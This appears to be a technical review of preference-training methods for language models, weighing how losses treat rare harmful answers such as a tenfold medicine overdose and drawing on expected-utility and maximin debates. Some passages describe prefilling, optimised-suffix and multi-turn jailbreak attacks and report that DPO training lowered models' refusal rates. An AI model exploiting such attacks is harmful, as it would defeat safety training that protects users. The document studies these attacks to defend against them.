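| Discount at rank r | Top pair relative to bottom pair | GPT-4 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/√r | 12 | 40.5% ± 4.4 |
| 1/log(1 + r) | 21 | 42.8% ± 5.0 |
| 1/r | 28 | 43.4% ± 5.1 |
| 1/r² | 157 | 40.4% ± 4.2 |

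The win rate hardly changes when the emphasis on top-ranked responses varies thirteenfold. The test doesn't include a flat discount or one that favours the lowest-ranked responses, so it can't show that position is irrelevant. It does suggest that training could give the lowest-ranked responses more weight without reducing quality much. The evaluation used only win rates and general benchmarks, with no separate measure of harmlessness, even though the training data has "harmless" in its name.

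The cross-lingual method in *Language Chain in Alignment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests the same conclusion. It trains models to answer well in languages such as Korean and Swahili. Each list ranks four responses in this order: a good answer in the user's language, the same answer in English, a bad answer in the user's language, and the bad answer in English. The method's main weight is the tighter LambdaLoss bound, which depends on how far apart two responses rank, not where they are in the list. For the eight answers to the parent, this weight would reduce the top pair's advantage over the bottom pair from 36 times to 1.7 times.

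With Llama-3-8B in Swahili, Lee and colleagues' method won 62.2% of its comparisons with the model before preference training, against 47.0% for DPO. LambdaRank weights also did well in most settings, and equal weights did worse. The researchers attribute the failure of equal weights mainly to models answering in English, which their judge penalised. The bottom pair in their lists teaches a policy that a bad answer in the wrong language is worse than the same bad answer in the right one. For a Swahili prompt, an answer recommending ten times the correct dose would rank higher in Swahili than in English. They tested conversation, knowledge and reading comprehension, but not harm.

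Other work also gives reason to doubt small differences between losses. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) retrained a range of DPO-like methods under one protocol, with at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. Most of the advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared, and the tuned methods did about as well as DPO or worse. The study left out listwise methods, so it doesn't directly refute LiPO-λ. But Liu and colleagues compared losses at a single β of 0.05, and in the Qwen2-0.5B tests by Zhao and colleagues, moving β from 0.05 to 0.1 raised the equal-weight loss's score by 1.7 points. LiPO-λ's lead over DPO on the proxy judge was 2.1 points for summaries and 1.5 for dialogue.

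The newest ranking methods don't test for harm either. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) fits choice models to pairs, single winners or top-k lists. When a judge only picks a winner from eight responses, a useless reply and one that recommends an overdose are both recorded simply as losing responses. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) measures the whole order using Spearman correlation, which drops by the same amount whether the top two or the bottom two responses trade places. Its other main measures are whether the model finds the top response and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval.

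### Rejecting every bad response at once

Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that ranking harmful responses against each other is a mistake, because a loss like ListMLE treats a mildly harmful response as "preferred" to a very harmful one. Their method, Hard Preference Sampling (HPS), instead trains the model to prefer the best response and reject all the others.

The complaint has some force, depending on how many responses are harmful. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, and ListMLE pushes the top five of eight responses up and the bottom three down. If only the last two are harmful, both go down, so ranking them does no damage. If the last five are harmful, ListMLE at first makes the two least harmful of them more likely.

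Leaving out the ranking has a cost too, since the model no longer learns that an overdose is worse than a useless reply. HPS widens this gap in the lesson by concentrating on "hard" negatives, the rejected responses that come closest to the best one. It weights each rejected response by

q(y) ∝ e^(γ · r(y))

where r is a reward model's score and γ sets how sharply to concentrate. To save computing time, Zou and colleagues draw one rejected response per prompt from this distribution. With the parent's eight answers, using the labels as rewards and an illustrative γ of 5, the draw would be the slightly less clear correct answer half the time and the overdose less than 1% of the time.

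A better reward model would make this worse, because HPS gives a response less weight the lower its reward score. If the reward model scored the overdose as a catastrophe, at −10 instead of 0.05, the overdose would almost never come up in training. The rationale is that a model able to reject near misses will also reject anything worse. That seems plausible when bad responses differ from good ones by degrees. But the overdose differs from the correct answer by a decimal point, and a reward model that detects the error gives it a low score, so HPS would not count it as hard.

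Zou and colleagues prove that, in the limit of large γ and many rejected responses, the best solution maximises the gap between the preferred response and its closest rival. Every other response must then be at least that far below the preferred one, so the guarantee is the same for the overdose as for the useless reply.

One of the two datasets Zou and colleagues used, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), is suited to testing for harm because its 265,000 question-answer pairs are annotated separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used it to measure reward margins, meaning how much more the log-probability of the preferred response rose during training than that of the rejected one. They take a larger margin as a sign of less harmful output.

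On Anthropic's data, adding HPS to DPO raised the margin from 0.35 to 2.72. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the margin went from −5.44 to −5.36, so training still favoured the rejected responses on average. Models trained on Anthropic's data and tested on PKU-SafeRLHF had a margin of +5.73. It would be strange if training on safety data made a model that much less safe than training on other data, so the margin is probably a poor guide to harm.

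On PKU-SafeRLHF, another language model judged the HPS model better than the DPO model in 56% of comparisons and worse in 11%. But Zou and colleagues drew five responses from each model and reported only the highest-scoring one for each metric, which discards the responses most likely to be harmful. Their results support the claim that the model's best answers improved, but not their conclusion that HPS greatly reduces harmful content.

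### Dropping the pairs that training finds hardest

RAPPO takes the opposite approach to hard examples and filters out the hardest pairs. Zhu, Shi and colleagues argue in *Keep the Best, Forget the Rest* (ICLR 2026) that ambiguous pairs can otherwise dominate DPO's updates when the reference policy fits human preferences badly.

Their procedure takes a small batch of pairs and picks out those in which the reference policy doesn't clearly favour the preferred response. It ranks these by their current loss, discards the few with the highest loss, and trains on the rest of the batch. In one set of tests with 32 pairs per batch, discarding up to four raised the average reward, while discarding eight raised it by less.

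RAPPO uses pairs rather than ranked lists, so it has no bottom-ranked response. Its effect on dangerous responses depends on why a pair has a high loss. If an annotator clicked the wrong answer, dropping the pair is a good idea. But if the reference policy is more likely to write the tenfold dose than the correct one, and training hasn't fixed this yet, the pair would also have a high loss, and RAPPO might drop the example most useful for correcting the policy. The filter uses only probabilities, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

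The available results suggest that the benefit outweighs this risk, at least for common kinds of harm. In a test of controlled generation, Zhu and colleagues found toxic text in 6.30% of DPO's outputs and in 2.28% to 2.64% of outputs from three versions of RAPPO. The rates for three other DPO-like methods ranged from 6.49% to 8.11%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, RAPPO's helpfulness score was 34.8% higher than DPO's, and its harmlessness score was 21.0% lower, at 0.357. Zhu and colleagues count both changes as gains, so a lower harmlessness score presumably means less harm.

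These are the most direct measurements of harm for any method here, and they came from cleaning the data, without giving the worst responses extra weight. But a toxicity rate gives an insult the same weight as instructions that could kill someone. A rate of around 2% also reflects failures common enough to find in a few hundred outputs. If one answer in ten thousand recommends an overdose, such answers could become more or less frequent without noticeably changing the rate.

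## When does the order of bad responses change what a model says?

The main defence of top-weighted training is that the order of bad responses hardly matters if a model nearly always answers from the top of its ranking. The exact solution of the RLHF objective lets us check this directly, because it gives the probability of every response.

### The odds between two bad responses

For a single prompt, the objective is

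E[r(y)] − β · E[log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

where both averages run over the policy's own responses. Since r(y) equals β · log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β · E[log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)))]

The bottom of that fraction would be a probability distribution if its values summed to one. Dividing by their sum, Z, makes it one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

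β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy, and Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) note in *InfAlign* that no other policy is as good.

Z cancels when we divide the probability of one response by that of another:

π*(overdose) / π*(useless) = [π_ref(overdose) / π_ref(useless)] · e^((r_overdose − r_useless)/β)

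The odds between two bad responses depend on how often the reference policy produced each one and on the gap between their rewards. The good responses don't appear in the formula. If training raises the reward of the correct dose, both bad responses become rarer by the same factor, so the odds between them stay the same.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write each of the eight answers to the parent, the quality labels serve as rewards, and β is 0.2. The best answer gets 45% of the probability, and the top three get 85%. The overdose answer gets 0.50%, or about 5,000 in a million queries. If a judge is misled by that answer's confident tone and swaps the two lowest labels, the overdose answer's share rises to 0.83%, or about 8,300 in a million. If the judge instead scores it at −1.0, its share falls to about 0.003%, or 26 in a million.

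Putting the bottom two in the wrong order therefore makes the result worse by a factor of 1.65, while giving the overdose a score that reflects its severity improves it by a factor of 190. Lowering the overdose's score from 0.05 to −1.0 doesn't change the ranking, so a loss that uses only the order of responses is the same for both scores.

A uniform reference policy is unrealistic for a competent model, which would seldom write the overdose in the first place. If the reference policy writes it a thousandth as often as each of the other answers, the figures fall to about 5 cases in a million with the original labels and 8 with the swapped ones, but they still differ by a factor of 1.65.

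### When a model does answer from the top

The defence of top-weighting gets stronger as β falls. The next table uses the uniform reference policy again and shows the expected number of overdoses per billion queries.

| β | Share of the best answer | Overdoses, original labels | Overdoses, bottom two swapped | Overdoses, scored at −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 5.0 million | 8.3 million | 26,000 |
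| 0.1 | 67% | 83,000 | 225,000 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 92% | 0.16 | 1.9 | about 0 |

With β at 0.04, the defence succeeds. Swapping the bottom two labels now makes the overdose twelve times as likely, but only raises its probability to two in a billion. With a smaller β, the order of the bad responses changes their probabilities by a larger factor but a smaller absolute amount. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the policy gives all its probability to the highest-scoring responses that the reference policy can produce.

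*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives a β of 0.04 as typical of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Resetting the reference policy to the current policy during training also works like lowering β. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that solving the problem k times, with a reset between rounds, gives the same solution as solving it once with β/k, so five rounds at 0.2 would match one at 0.04.

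But β means little apart from the scale of the rewards, because the formula uses only the ratio of the two. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) used a penalty of 0.2 in experiments with one reward model, whose scores ran from about −7 to 7, and a penalty of 2 with another, whose scores ran from about −10 to 10. Relative to the spread of scores, both were weaker than a penalty of 0.2 with labels between 0 and 1.

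Developers can't make β as small as they like. Balashankar and colleagues point out that the penalty helps a model keep the abilities it had before preference training, and it can also keep training stable. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that when developers removed the penalty while training a trillion-parameter reasoning model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed and the reward eventually crashed. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes some of this loss of variety to the objective itself, since weak regularisation can make a narrow policy optimal.

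With a small β, the outcome also depends more on the top score. If a reward model fails to detect the misplaced decimal point and gives the overdose 0.97, the overdose's share is 33% with β at 0.2 and 60% with β at 0.04. This mistake would be at the top of the list, where top-weighted training is good at correcting mistakes.

Real training may also stop well short of the optimum for rare responses. Reinforcement learning directly lowers a response's probability only when the policy writes it, which happens less often as the response becomes rarer. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues demonstrated this by having DistilGPT2, a very small model, complete the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so that they could calculate the total probability of offensive completions exactly. Standard methods reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. A method that trained a second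 model to find bad completions reduced it much further, with nearly the same average reward.

### When good answers at the top are not enough

Heavy use is the simplest case. If each of n independent queries has probability p of producing a failure, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With β at 0.2 and the original labels, an overdose becomes more likely than not after 138 queries. Swapping the bottom two lowers that to 84, and scoring the overdose at −1.0 raises it to about 26,000. Over a million queries, at least one overdose is practically certain in all three cases, so the expected number of overdoses, n · p, is more informative. The formula also assumes independence, but *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that when a user asks a chatbot to regenerate an answer, the new one may depend on those before it.

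*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* comes close to directly testing the idea that models answer with their top-ranked responses. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to five models, without trying to get around their safety training. With greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. When the researchers drew 10,000 random responses to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 17.9%.

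The model that judged the answers may have flagged some of these by mistake. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once over 10,000 draws, even if every response were safe. But the same judge flagged less than a fifth of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the result for Llama-3.1-8B. The number of draws also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B initially answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but more after 1,000 draws.

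The order of bad responses also matters when the model has no good ones to choose from. The parent might ask about an unfamiliar medicine, and the model might be able to produce only the refusal, the useless reply and the overdose. If the reference policy is equally likely to write each of the three and β is 0.2, the model gives the overdose 16% of the time. Swapping the bottom two labels raises that 16% to 27%, while scoring the overdose at −1.0 instead lowers it to 0.1%. A small β protects less here, because even at 0.04 the overdose comes up about once in 530 answers, compared with once in more than six billion when good answers are available.

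Attackers can create this situation on purpose. In a prefilling attack, someone writes the opening words of a harmful answer and has the model continue from there. Most natural continuations are then harmful, and what the model learned about the best reply to the original question may not help much.

Filters raise a different problem because they block any response that scores below a cut-off. With the original labels, a cut-off of 0.10 blocks the overdose and lets the useless reply through, but if the bottom two are swapped, any cut-off that blocks the overdose also blocks the useless reply. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues needed a cut-off to count "egregiously bad" outputs. They set it very low, at −5 for the reward model whose scores ran from −7 to 7, and accepted that they would miss some bad outputs. A higher cut-off would have included many responses that were merely nonsensical or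 irrelevant, which also scored low.

An AI agent, which takes actions instead of only writing answers, may need to rank its fallbacks. For example, an agent that manages medicine orders in a hospital might be unable to reach a pharmacist and have to choose between delaying a dose, repeating the previous one and guessing. All three would normally rank near the bottom, so top-weighted training would have taught the agent little about choosing between them. Even an agent that always takes the highest-scoring available action depends entirely on how it ranks the bad actions once the good ones are gone.

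### Why a low score is not a low probability

These calculations assume that training reaches the optimum for a known reward. DPO instead uses implicit rewards, which measure only how much a response's probability has changed. A response that falls from 10% to 1% therefore gets a lower implicit reward than one that rises from one in a million to two in a million, even though the first is still 5,000 times as likely.

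DPO also controls only the gap between the two responses in a pair. The loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived doesn't contain Z, the term that connects the pair to every other response.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three responses. Training compares only A and B, and prefers B. The starting probabilities in the table are from the paper, but the two outcomes are invented.

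| | A (rejected) | B (preferred) | C (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Outcome in which the pair keeps its total | 23% | 47% | 30% |
| Outcome in which both fall | 10% | 20% | 70% |

B ends up twice as likely as A in both outcomes, so the DPO loss is the same. If A is the overdose and B is the useless reply, the lower row is excellent when C is the correct dose but disastrous when C is a different overdose.

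In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this drop in the probability of preferred responses "likelihood displacement", and found that it could be severe even when they trained a model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and the probability of "Yes" rose. In their explanation, DPO moves the model along the difference between the vectors that represent the preferred and rejected tokens. Much of what "No" and "Never" have in common cancels out, and what remains can point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

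Razin and colleagues then tried to teach two models to refuse harmful requests. For each request, a model wrote two responses, and a judge preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. The models were fairly safe already, so for more than 70% of the requests both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

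The result also complicates the case for teaching a model the order of its bad responses. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal, refusal rates fell too. A pair with a useless reply and one that recommends an overdose also compares two bad responses, and adding many such pairs to a DPO dataset could make some third response more likely. Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model is less prone to this problem, because the reward model scores whatever the policy generates, including responses that no one compared.

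To remedy this, they scored the similarity of each pair using the model's internal representations and kept only the most distinct 5% of pairs. Refusal rates then rose. Adding a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred response also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Filtering may not suit the parent's question, though, because a filter for distinct pairs might well discard the comparison between the correct dose and the overdose.

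### Training refusals directly

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) analysed why DPO is a poor way to teach refusals. DPO gives less weight to a pair of responses as the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer. With β at 0.5, as in their work, the weight falls below 1% of its maximum once the refusal's log-probability has risen by ten relative to the harmful answer's. This can happen because the harmful answer has become much less likely, without the refusal becoming any more likely. In their tests, the model was less likely to produce safe text after a harmful opening than it had been before DPO training.

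Their method, DOOR, replaces the gap with two separate goals:

loss = −log π(refusal | prompt + start of a harmful answer) − (2/β) · log σ(−β · log(π(harmful) / π_ref(harmful)))

The term on the left trains the model to refuse even after a harmful answer has begun, and this training signal doesn't weaken as the harmful answer becomes less likely. The term on the right lowers the harmful answer's probability relative to the reference policy. A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most for switching to a refusal, such as "cannot".

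The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The three attack columns show how often each attack succeeded, and the last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests.

| Training | Prefilling attack | Optimised suffix attack | Multi-turn attack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% |
| Imitating refusals | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% |
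| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% |

Most of the improvement on prefilling came from imitating refusals. The extra term for harmful answers helped more against the suffix attack, in which software searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply. None of the methods did much against attackers who steered the model toward harmful answers over several turns. DOOR lowers the probability of harmful answers, which DPO neglects, but it treats them all alike, so it can't penalize an answer that could kill someone more heavily than the rest.

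Later papers try to repair DPO itself. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) treats the penalty for leaving the reference policy as a function of t, a response's new probability divided by its old one. To resist displacement, the penalty must be lowest at a t of 1 or more, though this condition has not been proven sufficient. The KL penalty fails it because t · log t is lowest at about 0.37. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs that other methods filter out, and reports better results than two earlier fixes that add a term for the preferred response. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps ambiguous pairs, but uses them as local hints about which changes improve the model.

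Im and colleagues add a penalty to DPO that grows as the length-adjusted total probability of a pair moves away from its starting value. This favours the middle row of the three-response table over the bottom one. On Llama-3.1-8B, their version won 25.0% of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4, and DPO won 21.7%. Their version also raised the original model's average score on general benchmarks by 3.0 points, while DPO lowered it by 3.3.

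The tests measured general quality, not refusals or harm. Keeping a pair's total probability steady makes sense when at least one response is good, as in the pairs of refusals that caused the trouble for Razin and colleagues. For a pair made up of the useless reply and the overdose, the penalty would help move probability from the overdose to the useless reply, but it would also make it harder to lower the probability of both.

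## Would the average be enough if every harm were scored at its true size?

In the earlier example, lowering the overdose's score from 0.05 to −1.0 cut its probability by a factor of 190, and the objective was still an average. This suggests that developers could score each harm at its true size instead of using risk-averse training. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, supports this approach and implies that adding risk aversion to correct scores counts the same harm twice. Most objections concern whether developers can supply those scores, though some philosophers reject the theory itself.

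### Measuring harm with gambles

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to put numbers on outcomes by looking at choices between gambles. Suppose a paediatrician must choose between two ways of answering the parent. One always gives the useless reply. The other gives the overdose with probability q and the correct dose the rest of the time. The paediatrician prefers the gamble when q is tiny and the useless reply when q is large, so at some point in between the two are equally good. If that point is one in a thousand, then

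u(useless) = 0.999 · u(correct) + 0.001 · u(overdose)

where u is utility, a number for how good an outcome is. With the correct answer at 0 and the useless reply at −1, the overdose must be −1,000. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, but the ratio between the two losses is not.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose choices meet a few conditions. The choices can't run in a circle. Replacing one prize in a gamble with a better one must improve the gamble. And no outcome can be so bad that a person would turn down every gamble containing it, however small its probability. A person who meets the full set of conditions chooses as if maximising

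EU = Σ p(outcome) · u(outcome)

The philosopher John Rawls objected that these utilities mostly reflect people's taste for gambling, which he said has no moral significance. The economist John Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975) that the utilities measure how much people care about each outcome. Someone who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value the $1,000 at least a thousand times as much as the $5, perhaps because of a pressing need for a large sum. On this reading, the paediatrician's −1,000 already includes all the reluctance to gamble with a child's life.

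### Three policies for the same parent

The table compares three invented policies. The correct answer scores 0 and the useless reply −1.

| Policy | Useless replies | Overdoses | Average if an overdose scores −2 | Average if an overdose scores −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | −0.012 | −1.01 |
| Careful | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | −0.050 | −0.06 |
| Timid | 50% | 1 in 10 billion | −0.500 | −0.50 |

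The bold policy has the best average if the overdose scores only one point below the useless reply. If the overdose scores −1,000, the careful policy has the best average and the bold policy has the worst. The careful policy's average overtakes the bold policy's when an overdose is about 40 times as bad as a useless reply.

Now suppose a developer keeps the −1,000 and also averages over only the worst 1% of responses, as conditional value at risk (CVaR) does. The careful policy scores −2.0 and the timid one −1.0, so the timid policy wins. Compared with the careful policy, it gives about 45,000 more useless replies for each overdose it prevents. The paediatrician thought about 1,000 was a fair trade-off. Double counting the harm in this way leaves more parents without the answer they need at night.

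### Supplying the scores

A reward model is unlikely to learn a score of −1,000. Developers often clip or rescale rewards to keep training stable, and many labels run from 0 to 1. On that scale the overdose would be 0, the useless reply 0.999 and the correct answer 1, so a judge who rounds to two decimal places would give the last two the same label. Clipping scores at −10 preserves the difference between the useless reply and the correct answer, but the bold policy then looks better than the careful one again.

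Comparisons don't easily show how large a harm is either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, when two responses are seven points apart, only about one judgement in 1,100 should favour the lower-scored one, so a few hundred comparisons aren't enough to distinguish that gap from one of 999 points.

When scores are too mild, extra weight on the worst responses can correct the average without counting any harm twice. If clipping has turned the overdose's score from −1,000 into −10, a hundredfold weight restores the right average. But clipping also removes the differences among the worst responses, so an insult that deserved −10 would get the same hundredfold weight as the overdose.

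Sometimes nobody knows how large the harm is. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an overdose is 10 times as bad as a useless reply, because doctors nearly always catch it in time, and a 10% chance that it is 10,000 times as bad. The most likely figure favours the bold policy, but the average, 1,009, favours the careful one. Developers can therefore use expected utility without knowing the precise severity, but they have to average over the plausible severities instead of picking the most likely one.

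Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, build this kind of uncertainty into their mathematics. They treat the designer's true reward function as random, because even people who could eventually spell out their preferences start with only a rough idea of how to do it. Performance is the expected return, averaged over that uncertainty as well as over events. They then compare performance with two reference points:

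- Baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the AI agent.
- Orthogonal value is what a course of events unrelated to human preferences would be worth, such as one in which the state of the world is random.

Performance below the baseline is harmful, and more catastrophic the closer it gets to orthogonal value. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline. An agent that undoes most of what people have built falls a long way towards orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues reject worst-case value as the reference point because it describes a capable agent that is deliberately malicious. They are concerned with an agent that causes a catastrophe while pursuing something else, as people harm animals when they clear a rainforest.

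Their definition separates catastrophic from merely suboptimal performance but still uses the average, so it can't identify every rare disaster. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of ruining everything could still have an expected return above the baseline if it does enough good the rest of the time.

Scoring every harm correctly doesn't help if no overdose appears in the sample. In 1,000 responses, the bold policy has a 37% chance of producing no overdose. Its measured average would then be about −0.01 instead of −1.01, and it would probably look better than the careful policy. To estimate the overdose's contribution to the average within about 10%, a developer needs roughly 100/q responses, which is 100,000 for the bold policy and 10 million for the careful one. Raising the penalty for an overdose doesn't reduce that number. A risk-averse objective that relies on the same random draws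 has the same problem, and it may use even fewer of them.

### Judging a policy by its worst outcome

Rawls is the best-known defender of judging choices by their worst case. In his theory of justice, people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He compared their reasoning to the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

*Maximin rule of choice* (Mandle, 2015) notes that Rawls accepted that the maximin rule is not a suitable general guide. He thought it made sense when the person choosing can't estimate the probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options intolerable.

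He illustrated the rule with three options, each with payoffs for three possible circumstances, in hundreds of dollars: (−7, 8, 12), (−8, 7, 14) and (5, 6, 8). Maximin selects the third option because its worst payoff, 5, is higher than the worst payoff of either other option. But if the three circumstances are equally likely, the third option also has the highest average, 6.3 against 4.3 for each of the others. If the second and third circumstances are equally likely, another option has a higher average only when the probability of the first circumstance is below about 21%.

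That fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin leads to sensible choices only when it roughly agrees with expected utility. His example is a choice between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin rules the job out, however good it is and however safe the plane. Harsanyi objects to letting one remote possibility decide the choice, since a person who followed that rule could never cross a street.

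According to *Maximin Principle*, some of Rawls's defenders answer that extreme caution is rational because the choice of a society's rules is final and the stakes are so high. Others answer that the people choosing face uncertainty and have no probabilities to work with. Harsanyi thought this didn't help, because following maximin amounts to giving the worst outcome a probability close to one, which nothing justifies. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) separated the principle of favouring the worst-off from the rule for choosing under uncertainty, and defended the principle without relying on the rule.

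The lack of probabilities is a problem for AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* contrasts alignment with aviation, where engineers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Even that figure is a target for the safety argument, not a measured rate. Alignment researchers have no comparable base rates, AI systems keep changing, and nobody can list all the ways the systems might fail. This is a good reason to distrust a precise estimate of the average harm, but not to give every possible disaster the same attention.

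For a language model, maximin fails in an even simpler way. Suppose an answer recommending the overdose is 100 tokens long, and the policy gives every token at least a one-in-a-million chance at each step. The answer then has a probability of at least 10^−600. At a billion queries a day, it might take 10^591 days to appear, but because its probability is above zero, the policy's worst outcome includes the overdose, just as it would if half its answers recommended one. Maximin therefore rates the two policies as equal, and ordinary training can't improve the score.

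Developers can make some probabilities exactly zero by sampling only from the most likely tokens at each step. They could then use maximin to distinguish some policies, but they would still be judging each one only by its worst remaining text. A comment on *Worst case thinking in AI alignment* mentions a compromise, quantile-case performance, which engineers use to report how slow the slowest few web requests are. For the worst one in 10,000 responses, the bold policy's cut-off score is −1,000 and the careful one's is −1. For the worst one in a million, both are −1,000. The measure is useful, though it depends on the chosen quantile and doesn't reflect how much worse the responses beyond it are.

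Harsanyi did think maximin could serve as a practical approximation in subjects such as tax policy, because it doesn't depend on detailed comparisons of utility. Developers face a similar problem when they can identify catastrophic responses but can't measure how bad they are. A rough rule that doesn't need that measurement may work well for them, as long as it takes probability into account.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

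The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between maximin and the average. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that rational people can differ in how much they care about the worst that might happen, even if they agree on every utility and probability. For a gamble with two outcomes, the risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u(worse) + r(p) · [u(better) − u(worse)]

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the person's risk function. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and money has constant value, a coin flip between $0 and $100 is worth $25 instead of $50. Maximin is the extreme case, in which r(p) is zero unless the better outcome is certain.

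Her argument starts from choices that many people make and that expected utility can't represent, including a famous pair devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. With the utility of nothing set at zero, the first preference requires

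0.10 · u($5m) > 0.11 · u($1m)

and the second requires the reverse. No utilities satisfy both. Buchak thinks these people reasonably value the guarantee itself, which isn't a property of any single outcome.

If she is right, adding risk aversion to true harm scores isn't necessarily double counting. But moderate risk aversion barely affects the choice between the three policies. With r(p) = p², the bold and careful policies swap ranks when the overdose is 39 times as bad as the useless reply, compared with 40 times under expected utility. The shift is small because overdoses and useless replies are both uncommon, so the function nearly doubles the weight on each. To change the result much, r has to fall steeply just below certainty, which makes the rule start to resemble maximin.

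Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's can. One strategy is to redescribe the outcomes. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) rewrites her formula as

REU = Σ p · s · u

where s is the extra weight on an outcome. The s can go with the probability, so that an overdose counts as if it were more likely, or with the utility, so that it counts as worse. Doing both would square the weight, which is a precise form of double counting.

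Reward models normally give a response the same score whatever else the policy might write. But in Buchak's theory, an outcome's weight also depends on the probability of getting a strictly better one, as Easwaran (2026) explains in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*. With r(p) = p², the weight on an overdose with probability q is 2 − q, which is 1.5 for a policy that gives the overdose half the time and 1.999 for one that gives it once in a thousand answers. So no fixed score reproduces the theory exactly, but doubling the penalty comes very close for rare harms.

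### When losses do not average out

Pomona College's *Rawls and Utilitarianism* (2022) explains Rawls's caution by comparing repeated low-stakes gambles with a single, irreversible choice. Maximising the average suits the repeated gambles, because no single loss is devastating and the gains outweigh the losses over time, but it suits the irreversible choice much less well. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's result applies to one choice as well as to many, but the comparison still exposes a weakness in scoring each response separately.

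Suppose two models each answer questions about painkillers from a million parents a day. Each of the first model's answers has an independent one-in-100,000 chance of recommending an overdose, so about ten answers a day do. The second model is normally perfect, but on one day in 100,000 a fault affects every copy and all million answers recommend an overdose. The expected number of overdose recommendations is ten a day for both models, and their average score per response is the same.

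Hospitals could treat ten children but would run out of antidote long before treating a million. If the shortage made each overdose 100 times as harmful, the expected daily harm would be 10,000 for the first model and 1,000,000 for the second. Expected utility correctly accounts for this difference if it is calculated over whole days, but the usual training objective leaves it out because it scores one response at a time.

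Irreversible harm creates a similar gap. Imagine a system that earns one unit of benefit a day but has a one-in-a-thousand daily chance of a failure that ends all future benefits. A safer system earns 0.9 units a day and never fails. The risky system has the better daily average, 0.999 against 0.9, but its expected total over ten years is about 973 units, compared with 3,285 for the safer system. The true size of the failure includes all the future benefits it prevents, which are easy to leave out when scoring a single action.

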